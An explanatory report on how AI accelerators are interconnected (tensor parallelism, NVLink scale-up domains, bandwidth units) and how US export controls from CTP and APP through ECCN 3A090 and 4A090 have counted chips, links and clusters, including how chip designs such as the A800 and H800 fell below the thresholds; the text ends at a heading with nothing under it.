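# Wafer-scale and rack-scale AI systems and the rules that limit interconnect per chip

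## How AI chips are connected, and what an interconnect rule counts

A wafer-scale AI system uses a whole silicon wafer as one processor. Most manufacturers instead cut the wafer into many separate chips. A rack-scale system joins the processors in a cabinet with links so fast that software can treat them almost as a single machine. In both designs, data that would otherwise travel between products stays inside one. Engineers build them this way for speed, but the designs also complicate rules on AI hardware. Some rules limit a chip's interconnect bandwidth, the amount of data it can exchange with other devices per second. Others define a cluster of computers by the speed of the links between its machines. Which systems these rules cover depends on how their drafters define a chip, a machine or a link.

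### Why training needs many chips

A large language model consists mainly of matrices of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts step by step. Training runs on accelerators, which are processors built for matrix arithmetic. Most accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs). *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026) cites more than 10,000 GPUs for training OpenAI's GPT-3 and an estimate in the tens of thousands for GPT-4.

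Memory is the first limit on what a single chip can do. Rubin, the current data-center GPU from the American company Nvidia, has 288 gigabytes, according to Nvidia's specification table. A model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each takes up 2,000 gigabytes. Seven Rubins would barely hold it and would have no room for the gradients and other working values that training adds.

When several chips share a model, they have to exchange results. Suppose a program must multiply the row (3, 2) by a matrix with the rows (1, 4) and (5, 2). The answer is (3×1 + 2×5, 3×4 + 2×2), or (13, 16). If the matrix is split between two chips, chip A stores the first row and chip B the second. Chip A multiplies 3 by (1, 4) and gets (3, 12). Chip B multiplies 2 by (5, 2) and gets (10, 4). Each chip has done half the work, but they must swap their partial results and add them to get the answer. Engineers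 call this step an all-reduce, and they call splitting single layers across chips tensor parallelism.

Megatron-LM, software that Nvidia introduced in 2019, applies the method to the transformer, the design behind most language models. *Tesseract* (2021) describes Megatron-LM's two-process case, which ends with an addition like the one above. *Canzona* (2026) explains that two successive multiplications need only one all-reduce if the software splits the first matrix by columns and the second by rows. Each layer still needs four all-reduces per training step, two on the forward pass and two on the backward, according to *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021).

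Avesani and colleagues give the size of the data that passes through a layer as B × T × d × s, where B is the number of text sequences in the batch, T the number of tokens (word pieces) in each, d the width of the model and s the bytes per value. For one sequence of 4,096 tokens (a few thousand words), a width of 8,192 and two bytes per value, each all-reduce handles 67 megabytes. With 80 layers, which would make a model of about 64 billion parameters, the total for that sequence is 21 gigabytes.

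Other ways to divide the work require chips to communicate less often. In data parallelism, each group of chips holds its own copy of the model, trains on different text, and combines its corrections with those of the other groups once per step. According to *Canzona*, developers typically run data parallelism between machines and keep tensor parallelism within one machine, because tensor parallelism requires frequent all-reduces that tolerate little delay.

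### From die to cluster

A die is one piece of silicon cut from a wafer. One or more dies, often with stacks of memory beside them, make up a package, which a manufacturer sells and mounts as one part. Packages sit on a board or tray, trays slide into a rack, and a network joins racks into a cluster. In Nvidia's current rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, each tray holds two "superchips" with two GPUs each, according to WWT's *Inside the NVIDIA Rubin Platform*. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) puts the bandwidth of memory on the die itself at tens of terabytes per second (TB/s).

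| Level | What it joins | Bandwidth for one accelerator |
|---|---|---|
| Die | Arithmetic units and on-chip memory | Tens of TB/s |
| Package | Dies and stacked memory | 19.2 TB/s to the memory |
| Tray | 4 GPUs | 3 TB/s, both directions |
| Rack | 72 GPUs | 3 TB/s, both directions |
| Cluster | Racks, with thousands of GPUs or more | 0.45 TB/s, both directions |

Nvidia's table has no figure for the links between dies in the same package, although it counts 12 chips, memory included, in each Rubin.

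A Rubin GPU reaches the other 71 GPUs in its rack at the full 3 TB/s over NVLink, Nvidia's own interconnect, whether or not they share its tray. It reaches everything beyond the rack at 15 percent of that bandwidth. The 72 GPUs form a scale-up domain, a set of accelerators joined by the fastest links so that they can work almost as one device. The slower network that joins such domains, usually Ethernet or InfiniBand, is the scale-out network. Scale-up links run from millimeters to several meters and scale-out links from one meter to about two kilometers, according to *Co-design of Silicon Microring Modulator beyond 200 Gb/s per Lane* (2026). These ranges overlap, so length alone is not enough to classify a link. *Towards Scale-Up Networking* (2026) uses performance instead, defining the effective scale of a scale-up fabric as the number of accelerators over which it can sustain the bandwidth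 and short delays that the work requires.

Geometry explains much of the drop at the edge of the die. Doubling the side of a square die quadruples the area available for arithmetic but only doubles the length of the edge, where the connections leave. *Scaling Inference Prefill with High-Radix Photonic Interconnects* (2026) calls this edge the shoreline and notes that memory connections already occupy large portions of it. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* estimates that fetching a byte from DRAM, the memory outside the die, also takes roughly a hundred times as much energy as fetching one from on-chip memory.

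Sending fast electrical signals far over copper takes a lot of energy. *Scaling Inference Prefill with High-Radix Photonic Interconnects* puts the practical limit of a copper scale-up domain at one rack, or about 72 to 144 GPUs. The optical links it proposes would allow more than 1,152 GPUs, so the rack is a limit of current wiring and a poor choice for a permanent legal unit. Beyond the rack, GPUs communicate over scale-out networks, which sustain less bandwidth per accelerator. *Towards Scale-Up Networking* attributes this to shared network adapters, several stages of switches, and competition with other traffic.

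When the example model is trained across eight Rubins with the usual ring method of all-reduce, each GPU sends 1.75 times the 21 gigabytes, or about 38 gigabytes. That takes 25 milliseconds inside the rack, at 1.5 TB/s in each direction, and 167 milliseconds over the cluster network, at 0.225 TB/s. The arithmetic takes about 50 milliseconds at the chips' peak 16-bit rate, assuming six operations per parameter per token. Real systems fall short of all these peaks, and software can run some of the transfers during the arithmetic, but GPUs that split layers over the slower network would still be idle for most of each step.

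### How to read a bandwidth figure

Manufacturers and journalists quote bandwidth in several ways, and the differences are large enough that the choice of figure can determine whether a chip appears to be above or below a legal threshold. Network engineers count in bits (Tb/s), while chip designers mostly count in bytes of eight bits (TB/s), and the abbreviations differ only in the capital letter. Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* gives the bandwidth of the rack's network adapter as 1.6 Tb/s per GPU, which is 0.2 TB/s. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026* lists the same bandwidth as 1.6 TB/s, which is eight times the correct figure.

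Network speeds are usually given for one direction and NVLink speeds for both combined, so the adapter's 0.2 TB/s has to be doubled to 0.4 TB/s to compare it with NVLink's 3 TB/s. Nvidia's table gives the network speed as 0.45 TB/s for both directions combined. The extra 0.05 TB/s matches one GPU's quarter share of an additional 800 Gb/s network processor that WWT lists for the tray.

A rule can also count either one link or all of them. A chip with ten links, each able to carry 30 GB/s each way, has a rate of 30 GB/s per link in one direction, 300 GB/s across all links in one direction, and 600 GB/s across all links in both directions. US export rules have used both the narrowest and the broadest of these measures. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, set a threshold of 600 GB/s for the "aggregate bidirectional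 transfer rate over all inputs and outputs", excluding traffic to volatile memory, which holds data only while it has power. An older entry in the same control list covers equipment that links computers at more than 2 GB/s per link in one direction.

The 2022 wording excludes memory bandwidth, so Rubin's 19.2 TB/s to its own memory would not count, while its 3 TB/s of NVLink bandwidth would. Nvidia has published conflicting NVLink figures. It announced 3.6 TB/s, and its NVLink page still lists a total of 260 TB/s for the rack, where the specification table lists 216 TB/s. The 2022 rule resolved such conflicts by taking the highest value that the manufacturer claims in a manual or brochure.

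Advertised arithmetic speeds can also be misleading. Some chips can skip multiplications by zero when the zeros follow a suitable pattern, and manufacturers advertise the resulting "sparse" rate. The "dense" rate assumes that the chip does all the multiplications. For four-bit numbers, Nvidia lists Rubin at 50 quadrillion operations per second with sparsity and 35 quadrillion without.

### Total processing performance

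The US measure of a chip's speed is total processing performance (TPP). Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) defines it as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation,

summed over all processing units on the integrated circuit. MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate operations (D = A × B + C) per second, in trillions. The factor of 2 follows the industry's custom of counting the multiplication and the addition separately, so the operations per second on a datasheet usually include it already. The bit length is that of the longest input to the multiplication. Only dense rates count, and where a chip works at several bit lengths, the highest product applies. The rule's main threshold of 4,800 corresponds to 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, or 300 trillion at 16.

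Nvidia lists Rubin's dense 8-bit rate as 17,500 trillion operations per second, which gives a TPP of 140,000 (17,500 × 8). The dense four-bit rate of 35,000 trillion also gives 140,000, while the 16-bit rate of 4,000 trillion gives only 64,000. Rubin's TPP is therefore about 29 times the threshold. Using the sparse four-bit rate by mistake would give 200,000.

### Why rule-makers limit the links

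A limit on TPP alone treats a chip for one workstation and a chip for a supercomputer alike if they calculate equally fast, while a limit on interconnect is meant to separate them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) says that the most capable systems need thousands of chips working together, so a regulator could restrict the links between chips and leave consumer uses alone. It presents this as a targeted alternative to broad limits on access to AI chips. The US government used similar reasoning in 2022, when Kendler told exporters in *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler* (2022) that the restrictions covered only chips that were both very fast and able to send data very rapidly to other chips.

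A limit on interconnect slows training more than inference, the use of a finished model. A group of chips with fast links to one another can run a finished model on its own, since only the text of questions and answers has to pass in and out. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) builds on this difference and suggests that limits at the scale of about a hundred chips could be enough to make large training runs prohibitively slow, for example a hundred times slower, though not impossible.

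The case for bandwidth limits rests on current training methods, as *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) acknowledges when it calls high-bandwidth interconnection essential to frontier training, but those methods are changing. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) cites Google DeepMind work on distributed training that produced comparable models with a hundredth of the bandwidth previously required, and concludes that this undermines the premise of bandwidth limits. This is a serious objection to limits on traffic between groups of chips, but a weaker one to limits within a group. The DeepMind method saves bandwidth by spreading out and reducing the synchronization between copies of a model, and the chips that share one copy still have to exchange data at every layer. If anything, the method makes it more important how much computing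 power a developer can connect with fast links in one chip or one rack.

### Where the chip ends

A per-chip limit applies only to traffic that crosses the chip's boundary, and the manufacturer decides where that boundary lies. A square die with a 100 GB/s connection on each side has 400 GB/s of interconnect when sold separately. If the manufacturer instead leaves 64 of these dies joined in an eight-by-eight grid and sells the grid as one chip, the 112 connections between neighboring dies can carry 11,200 GB/s, but the limit counts none of it because it stays inside the chip. The grid also has 32 connections around its outside edge. If the designer wires up only five of them, the chip has 500 GB/s of interconnect and passes a 600 GB/s limit, with 64 times the arithmetic capacity of a single die.

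TPP, by contrast, rises as the boundary takes in more dies, because it sums the performance of everything inside. The grid's TPP is 64 times that of one die, so a manufacturer who wants a low TPP has reason to divide a processor into smaller parts. In 2023, US officials added a second measure, performance density, which divides TPP by the area of the chip's advanced logic dies. One official told reporters that it was meant to stop "chiplet workarounds", which string smaller chips together to reach similar performance, Export Compliance Daily reported. A manufacturer can therefore get under an interconnect limit by merging dies or under a TPP limit by splitting them, unless the rule defines what counts as one chip or adds a measure that does not depend on that definition.

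Nvidia's own descriptions leave room for different choices of unit. Its specification table lists the NVL72 as both 72 GPUs and 1,296 chips, and its NVLink page describes machines joined by NVLink as effectively "a data-center-sized GPU". If the unit is the GPU, a rule would count 3 TB/s of NVLink for each of the 72. If it is the rack, all 216 TB/s of NVLink would be internal wiring, and the rule would count only the outside network's 32.4 TB/s.

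## Supercomputer export controls: earlier rules for counting linked processors

US officials had to decide when the linked processors in a supercomputer count as one machine long before they wrote rules for AI chips. The Commerce Department required licenses to export computers above a certain speed to countries such as China and Russia. It needed a rule for adding up the speeds of linked processors, because otherwise a manufacturer could describe a large computer as many small ones and stay below any limit. The department has used two such rules. Under the first, slow links could reduce what a processor added to the total. The second, which replaced it in 2006, is based on the type of network rather than link speed.

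### Composite theoretical performance

The department began rating computers by composite theoretical performance (CTP) in 1991, according to *Export Controls* (2000), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. CTP is measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The 2001 edition of *Category 4*, the computer chapter of the US control list, gives a three-step method for calculating CTP.

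The exporter first worked out how many operations per second each computing element, typically one arithmetic unit, could perform. The second step was to multiply this rate by 1/3 + WL/96, where WL is the number of bits in each operand. A 64-bit operation therefore counted in full, and an 8-bit operation counted as 5/12 of one. (TPP, the measure for AI chips, gives an 8-bit operation only an eighth of the weight of a 64-bit one.) The product was the element's theoretical performance, TP. In the third step the exporter added the elements, from the fastest to the slowest:

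CTP = TP₁ + C₂ × TP₂ + … + Cₙ × TPₙ

The coefficients C reduced the contribution of every element after the first. For elements that shared memory, C was 0.75 however many there were. For elements with separate memories and data channels between them, C fell as the machine grew: 0.75 for elements 2 to 32, 0.60 up to element 64, 0.45 up to element 256, and 0.30 after that. The exporter then multiplied C by a link factor,

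k = S / 20, but never more than 1,

where S is the combined maximum data rate, in megabytes per second (MB/s), of all the channels connected to the element. A machine with 1,024 equal processors on fast channels thus had about 360 times the CTP of one processor. With shared memory it had about 768 times.

Exporters did not add together processors that were joined only by a local area network, by input/output controllers, or by any connection "implemented by 'software'".

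A machine with four processors of 40 MTOPS each, linked by channels that carry 5 MB/s per processor, has a link factor of 0.25. Each processor after the first adds 40 × 0.75 × 0.25, or 7.5 MTOPS, so the total is 62.5 MTOPS. Channels of 20 MB/s raise the link factor to 1 and the total to 130 MTOPS. The table compares this machine with one that has 16 much faster processors.

| Connection | Four processors of 40 MTOPS | 16 processors of 1,000 MTOPS |
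|---|---|---|
| Local area network | 40 each, not added | 1,000 each, not added |
| Channels, 5 MB/s per processor | 62.5 | 10,000 |
| Channels, 20 MB/s or more | 130 | 12,250 |
| Shared memory | 130 | 12,250 |

Slow links reduced the small machine's rating by half but the large one's by less than a fifth, because the note exempted the 2nd through 12th elements from the link factor when the elements were above 50 MTOPS. By August 2000 the fastest mass-market microprocessor reached between 3,000 and 4,000 MTOPS, according to GAO, so link speed affected the ratings of new machines only from the 13th processor on.

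Link speed also mattered in the formula only up to a fixed cap of 20 MB/s, so faster hardware soon made that part of it irrelevant. Another entry in the same 2001 list set its threshold for links between computers at 1.25 GB/s, more than 60 times as high, and the 3.6 TB/s of NVLink bandwidth that Nvidia announced for a Rubin GPU is 180,000 times as high.

### Clusters of ordinary computers

The exclusion of local area networks weakened the controls more. During the 1990s engineers learned to connect ordinary computers over a network and run one large calculation on all of them. Under the CTP note, each computer in such a cluster kept its own rating, so a buyer could import any number of machines, each below the threshold, and connect them after delivery.

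In *Building on the Basics*, a study for the Commerce and Defense departments, Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995) estimated the lowest performance at which export controls could still work. They put it at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS in mid-1995 and expected it to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade. They included machines sold as multiprocessors but considered clusters "only minimally". They recommended a separate study of networked systems, which were hard to classify with a single measure like CTP.

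In 1996 the government raised the threshold for civilian buyers in China, Russia and some 50 other countries to 7,000 MTOPS. GAO objected in a 1998 report that the Stanford study lacked evidence that computers at these levels were uncontrollable. The follow-up study, Goodman, Wolcott and Homer's *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998), concluded that hardware controls were still viable but much weaker than before. The Bureau of Export Administration, the Commerce Department's licensing office, listed better interconnect devices and the networking of small systems to solve large problems among the study's findings.

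By 2000 GAO was calling the controls ineffective. The threshold for the same group of countries had just risen to 28,000 MTOPS, but engineers had already built clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts. GAO printed a photograph of a cluster at a research center in India, one of the countries subject to the threshold. It also cited an analysis by Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, which found that clustering added only 10 to 30 percent to the computers' cost.

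The figure of 70,000 probably overstates the clusters' performance. GAO warned against multiplying one machine's rating by the number of machines, because this ignores the time the machines need to distribute tasks and exchange intermediate results. The Livermore analysis found that commercial clusters performed at most about a third as well as the best purpose-built parallel computers. Some calculations cannot be divided into parallel parts at all, so a limit on single machines could still be effective for them. Even so, a buyer with a suitable problem and enough skilled staff could exceed the threshold without a license.

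GAO collected 12 ideas for repairing the system, and several have reappeared in debates about AI chips. One was to count processors instead of rating them, but members of the Commerce Department's technical advisory committee pointed out that the computer industry had no agreed definition of a processor. Another was to rate each computer at the highest performance its owner could reach by expanding it, so a machine with four processor slots would count as a four-processor machine even if it shipped with one processor. That would have closed a gap for single machines, but owners could still have linked several machines into a cluster.

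A third idea was to control the switches and interface cards that join computers. Officials and industry representatives thought this would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, because the hardware was cheap and many countries made it. Industry representatives thought control might be possible only at the high end of the market, where the equipment was proprietary and buyers depended on the vendor's support. Scale-up links for AI, such as Nvidia's proprietary NVLink, look more like that high end, so the objection from 2000 is weaker against limits on these links than against limits on Ethernet.

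The government responded mainly by raising the threshold. In January 2002, it raised the limit from 85,000 to 190,000 MTOPS for countries such as China, India and Russia, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2002). The new limit was 27 times the 1996 civilian threshold. IT World Canada reported that the administration justified the increase partly with evidence that other countries could build clusters to rival supercomputers. GAO again found the justification inadequate.

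### Adjusted peak performance

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) replaced CTP with adjusted peak performance (APP) for computers. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 40 states that coordinate their export controls, had agreed on the change the previous December. One complaint about CTP was that it counted short operations, which cheap microprocessors performed in large numbers for multimedia, and so could overstate a machine's scientific capability by up to a factor of two. Another was that CTP did not distinguish commodity systems from vector supercomputers, which apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers and had more value for national security work.

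APP counts only additions and multiplications on floating-point numbers of 64 bits or more:

APP = W₁ × R₁ + W₂ × R₂ + … + Wₙ × Rₙ

Here R is a processor's peak rate in trillions of operations per second, and W is 0.9 for a vector processor and 0.3 for any other. The weights reflect how much of its peak speed each type tended to achieve in practice. The unit is the weighted teraflops (WT), and the first threshold was 0.75 WT.

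The formula has no term for links. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that people had proposed measures with memory or interconnect bandwidth since 1999, but that all of them "raised definitional problems" or needed even more confidential data from manufacturers than CTP did. The bureau's companion guide, *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006), says that a rating for export control has to be easy to complete, independent of software, open to government audit and expressible as one number. These requirements are sensible, and later proposals for bandwidth limits have to meet them too.

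Which processors are counted together still depends on how they are connected. Under two notes to the formula, exporters must add processors that share memory and are specially designed for aggregation, and also processors with separate memories that work together through specially designed hardware. They must not add processors joined by local area networks, input/output controllers or software. According to the guide, Ethernet, InfiniBand, Fibre Channel, Myrinet, PCI and RapidIO are industry standards and do not require addition, so a cluster on such a network has the APP of its fastest node. If the nodes are connected by a proprietary high-performance network, such as SGI's NUMAlink or IBM's High Performance Switch, the exporter must add up all of them.

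The guide's worked examples show how large the effect can be.

| System | Network between nodes | Processors added | APP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opteron cluster, any size | Ethernet | 4 | 0.00624 WT |
| Cray XT3, 4,096 processors | Proprietary | 4,096 | 6.39 WT |
| SGI Altix 4700, 10,240 processors | InfiniBand and Ethernet | 512 | 0.983 WT |

The Opteron cluster and the Cray use processors of the same speed, each worth 0.00156 WT. If a buyer joins 4,096 of them in four-processor servers over Ethernet, the rating is less than a hundredth of the threshold. On Cray's network, the same number of processors has a rating more than eight times the threshold. The Altix has 20 nodes of 512 processors, with NUMAlink inside each node and standard networks between them, so only one node counts toward the rating. At 0.983 WT, it was still above the threshold. With 390 processors per node, the rating would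 have been 0.749 WT, below the threshold, and the customer could have had as many nodes as the network would support.

APP therefore did not solve the problem of clusters. The bureau had accepted that it could not control them, and it justified the threshold of 0.75 WT partly by citing Chinese commodity clusters on the public list of the 500 fastest supercomputers. It expected applications for computer licenses to fall by about 90 percent, or six fewer over the following six months. Distinguishing between proprietary and standard networks fits this approach because it identifies the machines that only a few companies could supply. But the distinction does not reliably indicate a machine's performance, since a standard network may be nearly as fast as a proprietary one. A manufacturer could lower a system's rating by adopting a standard network.

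APP depends less on packaging than the per-chip interconnect limits described earlier do. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security guide, it makes no difference whether a processor consists of several chips, one chip or a fraction of a chip. If the grid of 64 dies from the previous section could do 64-bit arithmetic, its APP would be the same whether the manufacturer left the dies joined or cut them apart and reconnected them with a proprietary network. By the same reasoning, an NVL72 rack would count as one computer with 72 GPUs, because NVLink is proprietary. A hundred such racks connected by InfiniBand would have the same APP as one rack.

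Governments have kept raising the threshold. The *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary* rule, for instance, brought another increase in 2016.

### Paragraph g and the backplane note

The computer limits are in export control classification number (ECCN) 4A003 of the US control list. In the 2006 text, paragraph b covered computers above 0.75 WT. Paragraph c covered boards specially designed to be combined with others into a computer above that limit, even if no single board exceeded it. A board was exempt if it belonged to a product family whose largest configuration stayed below the limit.

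Paragraph g covered equipment specially designed for the "external interconnection" of digital computers at data rates above 1.25 GB/s (10 gigabits per second). The 2001 edition had the same wording and threshold. Neither text specified whether the rate applied to one link or several, or to one direction or both. The later threshold is explicitly 2 GB/s per link in one direction, but it does not limit the number of links. Carrying the outgoing half of a Rubin's 3.6 TB/s at that rate would take 900 links.

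A neighboring entry, 4A994, which imposed lighter controls for anti-terrorism reasons, avoided this weakness. It covered certain processor boards if the combined data rate of all their channels to other processors exceeded 40 MB/s. US officials returned to a combined rate in 2022, when they set the 600 GB/s limit for AI chips in ECCN 3A090.

A note to paragraph g exempted several kinds of equipment from the control. One was "internal interconnection equipment (e.g., backplanes, buses)". A backplane is the panel that a machine's boards plug into, and a bus is a set of wires that its parts share. The note also exempted passive equipment, which would include plain cables, as well as "network access controllers" and "communication channel controllers". Ordinary network cards appear to have been exempt too, because 4A994 classed local area network interfaces as network access controllers.

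Excluding internal links was reasonable for the scientific computers of the time. For example, two computers of 0.5 WT each did not exceed 0.75 WT individually, but paragraph g covered equipment specially designed to join them externally at 10 GB/s. If the manufacturer instead built both into one cabinet with a specially designed 10 GB/s backplane, paragraph g no longer applied. But the exporter had to add the processors together, so the cabinet needed a license under paragraph b as a computer of 1 WT.

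The treatment of the link also depended on what the manufacturer considered to be one computer, which the word "external" did not settle. The links between trays in a rack are external if each tray is a computer, but internal if the whole rack is. In the latter case, the copper backplane of an NVL72 would seem to qualify for the exclusion on two grounds, as a backplane and as passive equipment.

Paragraph b could make up for this only where APP measured the machine's useful speed. A processor that cannot do 64-bit floating-point arithmetic has an APP of zero, and so does any group of them. A machine built only from accelerators for 8-bit and 16-bit training would therefore fall outside paragraph b at any size. Paragraph g would not cover its fast links either once they were internal.

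## The 600 GB/s limit of October 2022 and what replaced it

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security added two entries to the control list to cover AI hardware that the limits on computers could miss. ECCN 3A090 covers fast chips, and ECCN 4A090 covers computers that contain them. At first, exporting a chip to China required a license only if the chip combined fast arithmetic with fast links to other chips. Nvidia slowed the links on its best chips to get them below the limit, and after 13 months the bureau replaced the interconnect test with a second measure of arithmetic performance. Later restrictions limited bandwidth again, mostly between a chip and its memory.

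### The two conditions of 3A090

The interconnect condition applied to chips with a total transfer rate of 600 GB/s or more, counted over all links in both directions. This total included the connection to the host processor and traffic to flash storage, because the rule exempted only volatile memory. The condition covered chips that "have or are programmable to have" this rate, so a manufacturer could not avoid it with a software setting that customers could undo.

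To fall under the rule, a chip also had to score 4,800 or more when its trillions of operations per second were multiplied by the bit length of the operation. Most chips would reach this score through digital processors that execute instructions. The rule also counted analog units and digital units that calculate without instructions, such as artificial neurons built in hardware. Since an analog signal has no bit length, the exporter multiplied the speed of analog units by 8. The rule added the scores from all three types of unit, so a designer could not stay below 4,800 by dividing the arithmetic among them.

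Exporters found the arithmetic score hard to calculate. One commenter told the Bureau of Industry and Security that the industry had no consistent definition of an operation. The bit length was also unclear, because the 2022 rule used the longest input or output. AI chips often multiply 8-bit numbers and add the products to a 32-bit total. A literal reading would count this as a 32-bit operation and give the chip four times the score, but the rule's example counted 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second as 4,800. TPP, which replaced the score in 2023, is based only on the bit length of the inputs to the multiplication.

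The 2022 rule also created a lower tier, ECCN 3A991.p, for chips with either at least 8 trillion operations per second or at least 150 GB/s of links, so fast links alone can place a chip in this tier. It is less restrictive, requiring a license mainly for destinations such as Iran and North Korea. The 2023 rule amended a technical note to 3A991.p but apparently kept the 150 GB/s test.

### The A800 and H800

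Nvidia's A100, a data-center GPU from 2020, was just above the arithmetic limit and had exactly 600 GB/s of NVLink bandwidth. The newer H100 was far above both limits. Nvidia designed a version of each for China, the A800 and the H800, with the same speed in AI arithmetic but only 400 GB/s of NVLink bandwidth. The table's score for the H100 and H800 comes from Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*, which gives it for the later H200, a chip with the same arithmetic speed.

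| Chip | Arithmetic score | NVLink | All links, with host connection | License for China under the 2022 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 GB/s | 664 GB/s | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 GB/s | 464 GB/s | No |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 GB/s | 1,028 GB/s | Yes |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 GB/s | 528 GB/s | No |

How much slower links delay a program depends on how much it communicates. In the earlier example of eight GPUs that train one model together, each sends about 38 gigabytes per sequence. If the model fits in their memory, these transfers take 84 milliseconds on H100s and 188 on H800s. The arithmetic takes about 200 milliseconds on either chip at its peak rate. If the GPUs never calculate and communicate at the same time, the H800s take 37 percent longer for the whole step. If the software runs all the transfers during the arithmetic, the H800s are just as fast.

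The same calculation gives a loss of at most 8 percent for the A800. Its arithmetic is slower, so communication takes up a smaller share of each step, and Nvidia cut its link bandwidth by only a third.

Reducing the chip's arithmetic speed instead would have hurt performance much more, because Nvidia would have had to cut an H100's speed by 70 percent to bring it below 4,800. Customers could also adapt their software to the slower links. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s without tensor parallelism, the method that depends most on fast links.

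### Why the bureau dropped the interconnect test

In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security announced that it would no longer use interconnect bandwidth to identify restricted chips. In its press release, it cited public comments, recent technological developments and an analysis of the 2022 rule's effect on national security. The bureau gave a more specific reason in the text of the new rule: it had learned that some chips outside the 2022 limits offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". Export Compliance Daily reported that the new limits covered the A800 and H800.

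These reasons count against the design of the 2022 test more than against interconnect as a measure. A chip needed a license only if it reached both thresholds, so a manufacturer could stay below whichever was easier, which for Nvidia was interconnect bandwidth. A rule that restricted chips for exceeding either threshold would have covered the H800 for its processing performance alone, but it would also have covered fast gaming chips with little interconnect bandwidth, which the bureau had wanted to exempt.

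One passage in the 2023 rule contradicts the announcement. A commenter asked for a definition of the aggregate bidirectional transfer rate, and the bureau replied that it "retains this parameter in the revised ECCN 3A090". The revised entry contains no transfer rate, so the reply is probably left over from an earlier draft.

### The thresholds of 2023

The new version of 3A090 combines TPP with performance density, or TPP per square millimeter of advanced logic die.

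| TPP | Performance density | Paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | 3A090.a |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | 3A090.a |
| 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 | 3A090.b |
| 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 | 3A090.b |

Data-center chips in paragraph a needed a license, which the bureau would normally refuse for China. For chips in paragraph b, an exporter could instead notify the bureau and wait 25 days to see whether the government objected.

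Without the interconnect test, the bureau needed another way to separate gaming chips from data-center chips, so it used what the manufacturer designed and marketed them for. A chip with a TPP below 4,800 is exempt if its maker does not design or market it for data centers. Chips at 4,800 or more are not exempt, although exporters of gaming chips could use the notification procedure. A gaming chip with a TPP of 5,000 and slow links was therefore not subject to 3A090 in 2022 but was a year later.

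The performance density threshold is aimed at manufacturers who divide a large chip into small ones. Suppose an 800-square-millimeter die has a TPP of 6,400, for a density of 8. If the manufacturer splits the design into two chips, each has a TPP of 3,200, below the main threshold. But each also has half the area, so its density is still 8 and it falls under paragraph a. Four chips with a TPP of 1,600 each would also fall under paragraph a.

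The density test does not apply below a TPP of 1,600. If the manufacturer splits the same design into five chips, each has a TPP of 1,280 and needs no license under 3A090. A buyer would have to connect five packages to recover the original performance, and since 2023 nothing in 3A090 has limited the speed of those connections. An interconnect limit would be most useful for chips like these.

Manufacturers can also lower the density by adding die area. This is expensive because the rule counts only logic dies with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional transistors used in advanced manufacturing processes. Memory and cheap dies from older processes do not help. A chip with a TPP of 3,000 would need more than 1,875 square millimeters of advanced silicon to get below a density of 1.6.

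Just below a TPP of 2,400, the requirement is much easier to meet, since any density under 3.2 is enough. Nvidia designed its next chip for China, the H20, to fit within these limits, with a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9.

### How 4A090 reaches computers

An exporter could avoid a rule that covered only chips by mounting them on a board and shipping the board. ECCN 4A090 therefore covers computers, electronic assemblies and components that contain integrated circuits, "any of which exceeds the limit in 3A090.a", so one controlled chip is enough. A commenter asked the Bureau of Industry and Security to exempt computers with a single such chip if the manufacturer had not included it to evade the license requirement. The bureau refused because it did not want exporters to get around 3A090 by putting chips into larger products.

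4A090 applies to whole computers, but it does not add up the performance of their chips. The bureau wrote that both entries control items by "the performance of a single chip", while APP describes the aggregate performance of several. A server with eight chips of TPP 1,500 has a combined TPP of 12,000, but no single chip reaches 1,600, so the server is outside 4A090 however fast its internal links are. A rack with a hundred of these chips would also be outside it.

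Entry 4A090 applies only to general-purpose computers. In reply to another comment, the bureau said that it would not classify a router or switch as a computer, so 4A090 would not cover one even if it met the performance limits. A computer with controlled chips may also fall under other entries, for example because it exceeds the APP limit in 4A003 or contains encryption. In 2023 the bureau added a paragraph z to nine entries, including 4A003, to identify products that also reach the 3A090 or 4A090 limits.

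The rules cover whole clusters separately, under the term "supercomputer". They define this as a system that can perform at least 100 quadrillion 64-bit operations per second, or 200 quadrillion 32-bit operations per second, within 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,180 cubic meters). Exporters need a license for many items if they know the items will go into a supercomputer in China.

A commenter asked whether the type of interconnect mattered. The bureau answered that supercomputers typically have thousands of cores in one location, connected by a high-speed network "such as Infiniband or Ethernet". It excluded computers connected over long distances through the internet. The guide to APP had told exporters not to add processors across InfiniBand or Ethernet, so a cluster that counted as many small computers under 4A003 can be one machine under the supercomputer definition. That definition still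 ignores 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic, so a cluster of chips that could only do those kinds of arithmetic would have no score.

### What the rules call an integrated circuit

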